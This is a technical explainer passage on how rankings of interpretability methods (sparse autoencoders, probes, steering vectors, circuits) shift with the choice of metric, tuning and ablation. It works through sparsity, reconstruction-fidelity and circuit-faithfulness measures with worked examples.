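# Fair comparison of interpretability methods when results depend on metrics and tuning

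## What is compared when two interpretability methods are compared

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. Mechanistic interpretability is the part that studies a network's internal computations as well as its inputs and outputs. A paper that introduces a new interpretability method usually reports that it beats an older one. That result also depends on the metric, the model, the data and the effort spent on each method, and changing any of these can change which method wins.

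### Inside a language model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. For every token and at every layer, the model computes long lists of numbers. Any such number, or vector of numbers, is an activation. The most important vector is the residual stream, which runs through the whole stack. Each layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back:

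stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between token positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward layer) works on each position separately. It multiplies its input h by a weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function σ to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies again:

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

In the original transformer, σ was ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Each entry of σ(W₁h + b₁) is one MLP neuron, and there are usually far more neurons than entries in h. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, that the individual neuron is a real unit of the computation because σ acts on each neuron separately. Nothing in the residual stream singles out individual coordinates in this way, so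 finding meaningful units there requires looking for directions, which are weighted combinations of coordinates.

### The main methods

Neurons take the least work to interpret because they already exist in the network. A researcher collects the texts on which a neuron has high activations and looks for what they have in common. Often a neuron responds to several unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. It is still a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for every concept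 to have its own. In 2026, researchers again began to dispute how bad neurons really are as units of interpretation.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used one to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer, and in 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI applied the technique to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. An SAE rewrites an activation vector h, which has d entries, as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of m directions, where m is much larger than d. The encoder computes how strongly each direction is present:

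z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

The decoder adds the directions up in those amounts to give a reconstruction ĥ:

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the dictionary. One column together with its entry in z is a feature, which some papers call a latent. Training minimises the following loss, averaged over a large number of activations:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖₂² + λ‖z‖₁

Here ‖h − ĥ‖₂² is the squared error of the reconstruction, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the feature activations, and λ sets how heavily the loss penalises that sum. The choice of λ can change which encoding training favours. Suppose one encoding of an activation has an error of 4 and a feature sum of 10, and another has an error of 6 and a feature sum of 6. With λ = 0.1 the losses are 5.0 and 6.6, so training favours the more accurate encoding, but with λ = 1 they are 14 and 12, so it favours the sparser one.

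Researchers care about L0, the average number of features active on a token, but its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't minimize it directly. The standard loss penalizes the sum of activations instead. Designers usually fix the length of the decoder columns at one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns, without increasing sparsity. The penalty also reduces the activations of features that are clearly present, which is called shrinkage. Newer variants address this in different ways: TopK SAEs keep the k largest activations and set the rest to zero, JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each feature, and Gated SAEs compute whether a feature is active separately from how active it is.

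A transcoder has the same two-part form as an SAE but a different target. It reads the input of an MLP layer and learns to produce that layer's output, so its features represent the layer's computation and not just the result. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, motivate the change by arguing that SAE features are hard to trace through an MLP layer because each is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Because the targets differ, a transcoder's reconstruction error and an SAE's are not directly comparable.

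To build a probe, a researcher picks a concept, labels examples of it, and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the model's activations. A linear probe computes g(Wh + b), where h is the activation vector, W and b are learned, and g turns the result into a prediction. High accuracy means that the activations contain information about the concept, not that the model uses it.

Steering vectors change a model's behaviour. Researchers often compute a steering vector v by taking the average activation over examples of a wanted behaviour and subtracting the average over examples of an unwanted one. While the model runs, they replace the activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength, and observe how the output changes.

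A circuit is a small part of the network's computation that is supposed to produce a given behaviour. In a graph of the model, the nodes are attention heads, MLP layers, neurons or features, the edges are the flow of information between them, and a circuit is a subgraph. Researchers test a circuit by ablating everything outside it, which means replacing those activations with zero, an average or values from another input. The circuit's faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that remains.

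### The missing answer key

The features of a language model have no labels that people can check, unlike the images in a classification benchmark. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the field lacks even a satisfying formal definition of a feature. They also describe networks with known answers, such as those with weights compiled from a simple program. These can catch a method that fails outright, but they are very different from a commercial language model.

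Several dictionaries can fit the same activations, so more data would not show which one is correct. Take a toy network with two-dimensional activations and three inputs: a red square gives (1, 0), a blue ball gives (0, 1) and a red ball gives (1, 1). A dictionary with one direction for "red" and one for "ball" reconstructs all three exactly, using 4/3 features per input on average. A second dictionary adds a unit-length direction for "red ball" and uses only that for the third input. Its reconstruction is also exact, but it uses one feature per input, and its feature activations sum to about 3.4 instead of 4. The SAE loss is therefore lower for the second dictionary. But the loss doesn't measure how later layers use the vector, which determines whether the network treats "red ball" as one thing or two. Barez and colleagues call the general problem identifiability and advise researchers to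 present SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition, not as the true features.

So researchers use substitute measures: how closely a reconstruction matches the original, how well the model still works with the reconstruction in place, how well a written description predicts when a feature fires, or how much steering changes the output. Each family of methods has developed with its own measures. Researchers compare SAEs on reconstruction and sparsity, circuits on recovered behaviour, and steering vectors on behaviour change, even though, as Barez and colleagues point out, all three can be used to steer a model.

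### The parts of the claim that A beats B

It helps to write the score as a function of everything that goes into it:

score = S(m, c, t, q, M, D, r, b)

In this expression, m is the method, c its settings, t the tuning budget used to choose those settings, q the metric, M the model under study, D the data, r the random seed, and b the baseline, a simple alternative that shows what score is possible without any special merit. "A beats B" means that the score is higher with m = A than with m = B, and the claim is incomplete until the other seven values are specified.

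A fair comparison can use the same metric, model, data and baseline for both methods, but often not the same settings, since a TopK SAE has a k where the standard SAE has a λ. The methods also differ in how many settings they have. In the overview by Barez and colleagues, TopK needs only a choice of k, while JumpReLU needs a sparsity coefficient, a bandwidth for its approximate gradients and a starting value for its thresholds. Ten training runs cover one setting reasonably well but hardly cover three.

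The settings of a comparison include choices that seem minor, such as how to break ties. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained eight-layer transformers to predict the next step of short formal proofs and tested whether an ordinary model and one with 75% of its weights held at zero had the same circuit. The ten top-scoring attention heads in each model overlapped heavily when Sheng and Fu broke tied scores by a fixed rule, but far less when they broke ties at random. Comparing groups of connections instead of heads gave low overlap, in some cases close to chance. The models and tasks were the same throughout, so a claim that the two models do or don't "share a circuit" mostly reflects the comparison rule.

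The choice of data matters both when a method is trained and when someone interprets the result. Sharkey and colleagues cite an example of each. SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text generally had no good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text did. In an experiment on the language model BERT, people gave very different meanings to the same direction depending on which dataset the example texts came from.

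Barez and colleagues complain that many papers omit obvious baselines, such as random activations, individual neurons or methods that use only the model's behaviour. A weak baseline can also make a new method look better than it is. The standard SAE now serves mainly as a baseline, and because it has shrinkage, part of any gain over it may come from correcting shrinkage rather than from a better dictionary.

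When a change in the evaluation, and not in the methods, changes which method comes out ahead, the result is a rank reversal. The simplest kind comes from the metric. In this invented example both methods stay exactly as they are:

| Method | Share of model performance kept | Accuracy of feature descriptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.79 |

A scores higher in the first column and B in the second. Averaging the columns does not help much, because the winner depends on the weights. B leads by 0.835 to 0.815 with equal weights, but A leads when the first column carries more than two thirds of the weight. Real cases are similar. In *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a variant called p-anneal beat the Gated SAE on one metric and lost to it on another.

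### Reliability, validity and generality

When the ranking of A and B reverses, both results can still be correct, because the methods may be good at different things. Evaluating a reported win requires checking separately whether it would replicate, whether the metric measures what it is supposed to measure, and whether the win holds beyond the model and task tested.

Reliability is whether a result holds when the experiment is repeated. Suppose three training runs of method A, with different random seeds, score 0.79, 0.82 and 0.85, and three runs of method B score 0.78, 0.80 and 0.84. A has the higher average, 0.82 against about 0.81. But B scores higher in three of the nine possible pairings of one A run with one B run, so a paper that ran each method once would have had a one in three chance of ranking B above A. This is a practical concern for SAEs. Barez and colleagues report that often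 fewer than half of the features stay the same when only the seed changes, and that few comparisons of SAE variants have rigorously checked whether the gap between variants is larger than the gap between seeds. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four families of methods on scientific standards, and gives SAEs a fail and probing a pass on reproducibility.

Repeating an experiment doesn't establish validity, which is whether a metric measures what it is meant to measure. For example, a flexible probe may score highly because it has enough capacity to learn almost any labelling, whatever the activations contain. Barez and colleagues recommend a check that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, which is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. The difference is called selectivity. Suppose a nonlinear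 probe reaches 95% on the real labels and 85% on random ones, while a linear probe reaches 90% and 60%. The nonlinear probe is 5 points more accurate, but its selectivity is only 10 points, compared with 30 for the linear probe. Both results could repeat perfectly with every seed. Selectivity is the better guide to what the activations encode, though even a highly selective probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information. For a simple alarm that only has to flag certain inputs, accuracy on new inputs may be all that matters. A metric's validity therefore depends on its purpose, and readers can't judge it if the paper doesn't state that purpose.

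Generality is whether the result carries over to other models and tasks. Running more seeds on one model doesn't test this. Most of the evidence about SAE variants comes from two model families, Llama and Gemma, and Barez and colleagues consider it unestablished whether the findings hold for others. Wins on three sizes of Gemma are probably closer to one observation than to three, because the models share so much of their design and training. Similarly, a method that does well on factual recall may do poorly on reasoning.

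## Sparsity and reconstruction accuracy

Researchers usually judge a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on sparsity and reconstruction accuracy. It should use few features on each token, so that a person can read the explanation, and those features should add up to nearly the original activation, so that the explanation describes the real network. With a fixed dictionary, using fewer features normally reduces accuracy. Both properties have several definitions, and the choice of definition can change which of two SAEs ranks higher.

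### Measures of sparsity

L0, the average number of active features per token, rewards an SAE for leaving features at exactly zero. It takes no account of how strongly the others fire, so an activation of 0.001 counts as much as one of 50. L1, the sum of the feature activations, rewards small activations. Take two encodings that use four features each:

a = (5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1)

b = (3, 4, 0, 0)

The vectors *a* and *b* have almost the same length, about 5. By L0, *b* is sparser, with 2 active features to 4 for *a*, but by L1 *a* is sparser, at 5.3 to 7 for *b*. If the three weak activations in *a* are noise, *a* is effectively a one-feature explanation, and an SAE with a threshold of 0.2 would have given it an L0 of 1. If they carry information, a reader has four features to interpret, and L0 is the better guide.

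L1 also depends on the length of the decoder columns, which designers usually fix at one. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, describe an alternative, which is to multiply each activation by the length of its column before adding up. Without one of these corrections, L1 values from two papers are not comparable. Most papers therefore keep L1 for the training loss and report L0. (Work on circuits uses a different measure again, the number of components in the circuit.)

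An SAE can have a low L0 even when many of its features are dead, meaning that they never fire. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) counted a feature as dead if it had not fired in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of their features died. With better initial weights and an extra loss term, only 7% died in an SAE with 16 million features. The share of features that ever fire measures how much of its dictionary an SAE uses, but it depends on how many tokens researchers check.

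The opposite problem is a feature that fires nearly all the time. Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared how many frequently active features three kinds of SAE had, and the ranking depended on the threshold. JumpReLU SAEs had more features active on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did. At a 1% threshold, the two had similar numbers, except at higher L0, where Gated SAEs had considerably more. Fewer than 0.06% of features passed the 10% threshold, which is at most 79 in a dictionary of 131,000. These few features still matter for L0, which equals the sum of all the features' firing rates. If 79 features each fired on 10% of tokens, they would account for about 8 of the features active on an average token.

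The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, can measure this unevenness. It is 0 if all features have the same total activation and close to 1 if a few features account for nearly all the activation. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a coefficient of 0.903 for a TopK SAE at an L0 of about 128, with a tenth of the features accounting for 86% of the total activation. A new variant, AEN-SAE, scored 0.670, and about 3% of its features were dead. The TopK SAE had higher explained variance, so which SAE is better depends on whether accurate reconstruction or using features evenly matters more.

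Dictionary width, the total number of features, is not itself a measure of quality, but it affects how to interpret sparsity and reconstruction accuracy. A wider dictionary has more directions to choose from, so it can reach a given accuracy with fewer active features. An unlimited dictionary with one entry for every possible activation would reconstruct everything perfectly with an L0 of 1. Gao and colleagues describe that solution as structureless and consider it unfair to compare errors across different widths.

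Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose a measure that charges for width as well as for active features. Imagine sending the encoding of one token to someone who already has the decoder. For each active feature the message has to state which one it is, at a cost of log₂ D bits for a dictionary of D features, and how strong it is, at a cost of B bits. The description length is then at most about

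L0 × (B + log₂ D)

For a public GPT-2 SAE with an L0 of 65, 25,000 features and B = 7, this comes to 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 raw activations at the same precision takes 5,376 bits. For a dictionary with one entry for every possible 128-token text, the same formula gives about 2,006 bits. The paper prints 13,993, the result of multiplying the two terms in the bracket instead of adding them. The comparison slightly favors the SAE, because it explains only 93% of the variance while the alternatives are exact.

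L0 and description length can rank ordinary SAEs differently too. With B = 7, an SAE with 16,384 features and an L0 of 50 needs 1,050 bits per token, while one with 1,048,576 features needs 1,080 despite its lower L0 of 40.

L0 and description length can also give different results for feature splitting, in which an SAE adds a separate feature for a combination such as "red ball". Suppose "red" and "ball" each occur in half of all inputs, independently of each other. Two separate features give an L0 of 1. Three features for "red only", "ball only" and "red ball" give 0.75. This kind of splitting always lowers L0 by the probability that both concepts occur. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate description length by adding up the entropy of each feature, which is the average number of bits needed to transmit whether it is on. The total is 2 bits for two features and 2.43 for three, so splitting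 increases description length here. If "red" and "ball" instead occur together in 45% of inputs and each occurs alone in 5%, two features still need 2 bits but three need 1.57, so splitting reduces it.

Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits and compared those with the same reconstruction error. Features that looked like pen strokes gave the shortest descriptions, while the sparsest SAEs had features close to whole digits from the training set. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, object that description length only works when reconstruction error is equal, so researchers can't use it to choose the L0 for a dictionary of a given width.

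### Measures of fidelity

Mean squared error (MSE), the average of ‖h − ĥ‖₂² over many tokens, is the simplest measure of how well an SAE reconstructs activations. Its scale is that of the activations. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained more than 400 SAEs across the Gemma 2 models and report that the size of activations can vary by orders of magnitude between layers. The same MSE could be excellent at one layer and useless at another. Researchers correct for this by dividing by the error of a trivial guess, the average activation h̄:

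fraction of variance unexplained = E‖h − ĥ‖₂² / E‖h − h̄‖₂²

E means the average over tokens. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and one that is no better than always guessing the average scores 1. Explained variance is 1 minus this fraction.

Both measures weight errors equally in every direction, but the rest of the network may depend heavily on some directions and hardly at all on others. A third measure is therefore how much worse the model predicts text when it runs with the reconstruction in place. This is the increase in language-model loss, H\* − Horig, where Horig is the normal loss and H\* is the loss with the reconstruction. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

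SAEs with similar reconstruction error can differ in how much they harm the model's predictions. Lieberum and colleagues found roughly the same unexplained variance for SAEs on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs, but a consistently larger increase in loss for the residual stream. They suggest that this is because all later layers take the stream as input. An MLP or attention layer adds only a small part of the stream, so even a large error in that layer's output is small relative to the whole stream. In experiments on GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that TopK reconstructions harmed the model's predictions less than reconstructions from other types of SAE with the same MSE.

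Many papers turn the increase into a percentage called loss recovered. It uses a third loss, H0, which the model has when the researchers replace the activation with zeros:

loss recovered = (H\* − H0) / (Horig − H0)

A score of 1 means that the reconstruction does no harm, and 0 means that it is as bad as zeros. The trouble is that H0 depends on where in the network the SAE sits. In this invented example, the same model has an SAE at each of two sites:

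| Site | Horig | H\* | H0 | Increase in loss | Loss recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 3.0 | 3.3 | 12 | 0.3 | 0.967 |
| Y | 3.0 | 3.2 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.90 |

X has the better loss-recovered score, but Y increases the model's loss less. X scores well because replacing the activations at its site with zeros does severe damage, as it would in the residual stream. Y's site could be a single MLP layer that the model can partly do without. Loss recovered can be written as 1 − (H\* − Horig) / (H0 − Horig), so it depends on the increase in loss as a fraction of the increase that zeros cause. At a single site of one model, the increase from zeros is constant, so loss recovered and the raw increase in loss always give the same ranking. The rankings can differ only across sites or models, or between papers that ablate in different ways.

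Even when the ranking of methods is reliable, the percentage of loss recovered can overstate fidelity. When Gao and colleagues inserted their largest SAE into GPT-4, it recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to replacing the activations with zeros, but the resulting model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. They recommend expressing fidelity as this equivalent amount of compute. This measure is much easier to interpret, but it requires knowing how the loss of similar models falls with training compute, which outside researchers rarely know for commercial models.

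### The sparsity-fidelity curve

One SAE per method is seldom enough to compare methods, because each SAE gives only one value for sparsity and one for reconstruction accuracy. Suppose method A produces an SAE with an L0 of 40 that leaves 20% of the variance unexplained, and method B produces one with an L0 of 80 that leaves 15% unexplained. B's SAE is more accurate but less sparse. To compare the methods, researchers have to train another SAE with method A at an L0 of 80. Method A is better at that L0 if the new SAE leaves less than 15% of the variance unexplained, and worse if it leaves more.

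Researchers therefore train a series of SAEs with each method and plot a fidelity measure against L0 as a curve. They vary K in TopK SAEs, where it sets L0 directly. In standard, Gated and JumpReLU SAEs, they vary the penalty λ and measure the resulting L0 after training, so two methods seldom have points at the same L0. Gao and colleagues dealt with this by interpolating between neighbouring points. A method dominates another if its curve is better at every L0, and the best results that any method reaches at each L0 form the Pareto frontier. All the curves have to use the same SAE width, training data and location in the model.

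In 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 9B. They trained SAEs with 131,000 features at three sites in each of three layers, using 8 billion tokens per SAE, and measured the increase in loss on about two million tokens. At a given L0, JumpReLU was consistently better than Gated and equal to or slightly better than TopK. They called this a mild improvement and pointed out that it came from one model.

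Two points in the same paper make the gain harder to interpret. Five people rated 405 features without knowing which method each came from, and found the three kinds about equally interpretable, so the better curve did not come with more interpretable features. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also think Gated SAEs may already be close to the best curve for SAEs without very frequent features. If so, part of JumpReLU's lead might come from allowing features that fire on more than a tenth of all tokens, which tend to be less interpretable.

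Curves can also cross. In this invented example, the numbers are fractions of variance unexplained:

| Method | L0 = 20 | L0 = 50 | L0 = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

A is better below an L0 of 50 and B is better above it. Averaging doesn't settle which is better overall, because the result depends on the range averaged. A has the lower average over all three columns (0.217 against 0.223), but B has the lower average over the last two (0.155 against 0.175). Anyone choosing between them first has to decide which L0 they need, on grounds other than the curve.

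Comparing reconstruction accuracy at matched sparsity is still the standard way to present a new SAE. *Aligned Training* (2026) compares SAEs by explained variance and loss recovered at matched L0, for three dictionary widths on two models. It reports gains at all four sparsity levels tested for standard SAEs, and in the low-sparsity regime for TopK and BatchTopK (which keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, so the number of features can vary by token). Stating where the gains occur is more useful than claiming a general improvement.

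Adding more fidelity measures to the plot doesn't necessarily add much evidence. *AdaptiveK* (Yao, Zhang and Du, 2025) tested an SAE that uses a larger K for texts that a probe rates as more complex. On eight language models, it beat seven other kinds of SAE at equal sparsity on squared error, unexplained variance and cosine similarity. Some of the others needed more than ten times as many active features to match it. But all three measures compare the same h with the same ĥ, so winning on all three is not much stronger evidence than winning on one. On one model and data set, unexplained variance is essentially the squared error divided by a constant, so these two should rank SAEs almost identically. Cosine similarity is a little more independent because it measures whether h and ĥ point in the same direction and ignores length. If ĥ = 0.8h, the cosine similarity is 1 although the reconstruction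 is 20% too short, so this measure can't detect uniform shrinkage. The increase in language-model loss would have been a more independent check. Readers also have to check the definitions, since the paper's formula for variance explained is actually the one for variance unexplained.

### Better curves and better features

The toy network from the previous section shows how a dictionary can have lower reconstruction error but worse features. A red square gives the activation (1, 0), a blue ball (0, 1) and a red ball (1, 1). Suppose the dictionary has two directions, and only one may be active on each input. The correct directions, (1, 0) for "red" and (0, 1) for "ball", reconstruct the square and the blue ball exactly, but miss half of the red ball. The squared errors are 0, 0 and 1, for an average of 0.33. If the "ball" direction is tilted to about (0.53, 0.85), the errors become 0, 0.28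 and 0.11, for an average of 0.13. Training to minimise error would therefore produce the tilted direction, which represents "ball, with some red in it".

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same effect in a larger toy model, with 50 features in 100 dimensions. On average 11 were active at once, so the true L0 was 11. When they trained a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 11, it learned the 50 features exactly. With an L0 of 18, many of the learned features were still right but others were mixtures. With an L0 of 5, every learned feature was a mixture, containing positive amounts of the true features that tended to occur with it and negative amounts of those that tended not to.

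Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then built an SAE by hand from the 50 correct directions and ran it at an L0 of 5. Its MSE was 4.88, against 2.73 for the trained SAE with the wrong features. The trained SAEs reconstructed better at every L0 below the true one, so a training method that found the correct dictionary would look like a failure on a plot of reconstruction against L0. They also proved that below the true L0 the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it even if it starts there. Raising L0 later in training did not fully correct the features, but lowering it from too high a value did.

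Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, or whether it has one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest using the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of dictionary directions as a guide, because directions that mix features tend to resemble each other. In the toy model, this similarity was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs that they trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and probes that used a few SAE features also worked best near that value. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. If the estimate is right, much of the published comparison between SAE variants was done in the range where wrong features score better on the curve. The estimate is rough, though. At one Gemma layer, the similarity stayed almost flat over a wide range of L0, and at another, an L0 of 750 seemed too high for some features and too low for others.

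Setting L0 correctly doesn't remove the problem. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated artificial activations from 16,384 known features, about 34 of them active at once, and trained SAEs with 4,096 features. They deliberately made the dictionary too small because a language model probably has more concepts than any SAE has features. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick features one at a time to fit whatever error remains, had the best explained variance but matched the true features poorly. Matryoshka SAEs, in which the first part of the dictionary must also reconstruct the activation by itself, detected the true features best, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of up to 0.88, despite poor explained variance. When the true features overlapped more, Matching Pursuit explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well, which suggests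 that it was fitting the accidental overlap.

Other groups have found the same gap in different artificial data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs reached an explained variance of 0.67 to 0.73 on activations built from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, and recovered almost none of the features. A TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them in one of the two settings, so the task was not impossible. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) compares standard and TopK SAEs on a toy model that squeezes 32 features into 8 dimensions. It counts a feature as recovered if some dictionary direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it:

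| SAE | L0 | Reconstruction error | True features recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, λ = 0.003 | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 15% |
| Standard, λ = 0.01 | 10.7 | 0.0033 | 23% |
| Standard, λ = 0.03 | 7.9 | 0.0052 | 27% |
| TopK, K = 13 | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 11% |

TopK has about a tenth of the error of the standard SAEs on either side of it, but recovers no more features. The recovery figures vary by 6 to 10 points between seeds, so the table does not show that TopK is worse. Among the standard SAEs, the one with the largest error recovers the most features.

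*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason for these results. It analyses the case in which inputs rarely contain more than one feature. In that case, the reconstruction error is zero whenever the encoder and decoder together return each true direction unchanged. If the dictionary has more entries than there are true features, many solutions meet this condition, including some that contain none of the true features. In the paper's example with four features, the learned directions are rotated away from all four and the error is still practically zero.

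All of this evidence comes from data with known features, which real models don't provide. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on GPT-2 small using words with more than one meaning. They used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half, as with the "space" that astronauts walk in and the "space" between someone's teeth. For each sentence, they recorded which SAE feature fired most strongly on the word. A good SAE should give the same top feature when the meaning is the same and different ones when it differs. The standard ReLU SAE had the highest F1 score, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK, even though researchers had introduced the latter two to improve the sparsity-reconstruction curve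 and replace ReLU.

This result is weaker than it looks. Minegishi and colleagues tested TopK with K at 96, 192 and 384, and the higher values are very dense for a model whose activations have only 768 entries. They varied K and the JumpReLU threshold but did not match the methods on L0. The test uses only the strongest feature, which may reflect something other than the word's meaning, as they acknowledge. F1 is also lenient here, because an SAE that gave every word the same top feature in both sentences would score 0.67 without distinguishing any meanings. The experiment does show that methods can rank differently on a semantic test than on the sparsity-reconstruction curve. It doesn't establish that ReLU SAEs have better features in general, and Minegishi and colleagues offer the test as a complement to MSE and L0.

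### Necessary but not sufficient

Defenders of the curve can accept most of this. Gao and colleagues wrote in 2024 that improving it was not the end goal, and they added other tests for that reason. The argument for keeping the curve is that an SAE has to do reasonably well on both axes to be useful, even though that isn't sufficient. If it leaves most of the activation unexplained, its features can't account for what the model does, even if each feature is clear. And nobody can read an explanation that involves hundreds of active features on every token, however accurate it is.

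That justifies requiring some level of fidelity, but not ranking SAEs by it. In the toy model with 50 features, the hand-built correct dictionary loses to the trained one at an L0 of 5. Once L0 is high enough for all the features present to be active, the correct dictionary reconstructs the activations exactly, because its directions are at right angles to each other. A large error would therefore be evidence against a dictionary at that L0, but not at an L0 of 5. When the dictionary is too small, as in *SynthSAEBench*, the SAE with the best features can have a poor curve even around the true L0. It is therefore reasonable to use the curve to rule out SAEs that reconstruct very badly at a sensible L0, but a small lead on it is a poor reason to prefer one of the remaining SAEs. The cutoff remains a matter of judgement because the field has no agreed measure of an SAE's quality, as Lieberum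 and colleagues noted when they released their SAEs.

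## Testing circuits by ablation

Researchers rely on ablating everything outside a circuit to test it, because they have no target to check it against directly, as they do when they compare a sparse autoencoder's output with the activations it reconstructs. There are many ways to ablate, and the same circuit can pass the test with one and fail with another.

### Faithfulness and completeness

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) described what became the most studied circuit in a language model. The model is GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The task is to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to" with the indirect object, Anna. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured the logit difference, which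 is the right name's logit minus the other name's. It averaged 3.56 for the full model.

The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven groups. Some heads detect that Tom occurs twice, others steer attention away from Tom, and others copy the remaining name to the output. With the other heads ablated, the logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance. Wang and colleagues left all the MLP layers intact throughout, so the 87% reflects the 26 heads and the MLPs together.

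Newer papers usually subtract a baseline. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use these definitions:

faithfulness(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

completeness(C) = [m(M∖C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Here m is the average logit difference, M is the whole model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, M∖C is the model with the circuit itself ablated, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name. Suppose the average logit difference is 4.0 for the full model, 3.1 for the circuit, 1.3 for the rest of the model and 0.4 for the fully ablated model. Faithfulness is then 2.7/3.6 = 0.75 and completeness is 0.9/3.6 = 0.25.

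The baseline matters most when the ablation pushes the model towards the wrong answer. If the logit difference is 4 for the full model, 2 for the circuit and −4 for the fully ablated model, the circuit recovers 50% of the raw logit difference but has a normalised faithfulness of 0.75. Papers call both numbers "faithfulness".

Measuring completeness is necessary because networks have redundant parts. Suppose a model has two separate mechanisms for the same task, either of which is enough. A circuit that contains only one has a perfect faithfulness of 1, but its completeness is also 1, the worst value, because the other mechanism still performs the task fully when the circuit is ablated. Wang and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2. When they ablated all the heads that normally copy the name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5% because backup heads took over.

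Their own completeness test was stricter than the formula above. They removed a set of heads K from both the circuit and the full model, and required the two to keep behaving alike:

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every K inside C

F is again the average logit difference. Taking K to be the whole circuit gives the formula of Arora and colleagues, apart from the normalisation. The gap stayed small when Wang and colleagues removed random sets or whole groups of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging set one head at a time, they found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. They also tried a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that lower the right name's score. It came within about 0.1 of the full model, compared with 0.46 for the main circuit, so it would have ranked first on faithfulness alone. However, its incompleteness was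 easier to show.

### Six choices in an ablation

These results all come from one way of ablating. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that researchers have to make when ablating. No two of the seven earlier studies it compares made the same six choices.

Granularity is the size of the units in the circuit, which can be whole layers, attention heads and MLPs, single neurons or SAE features.

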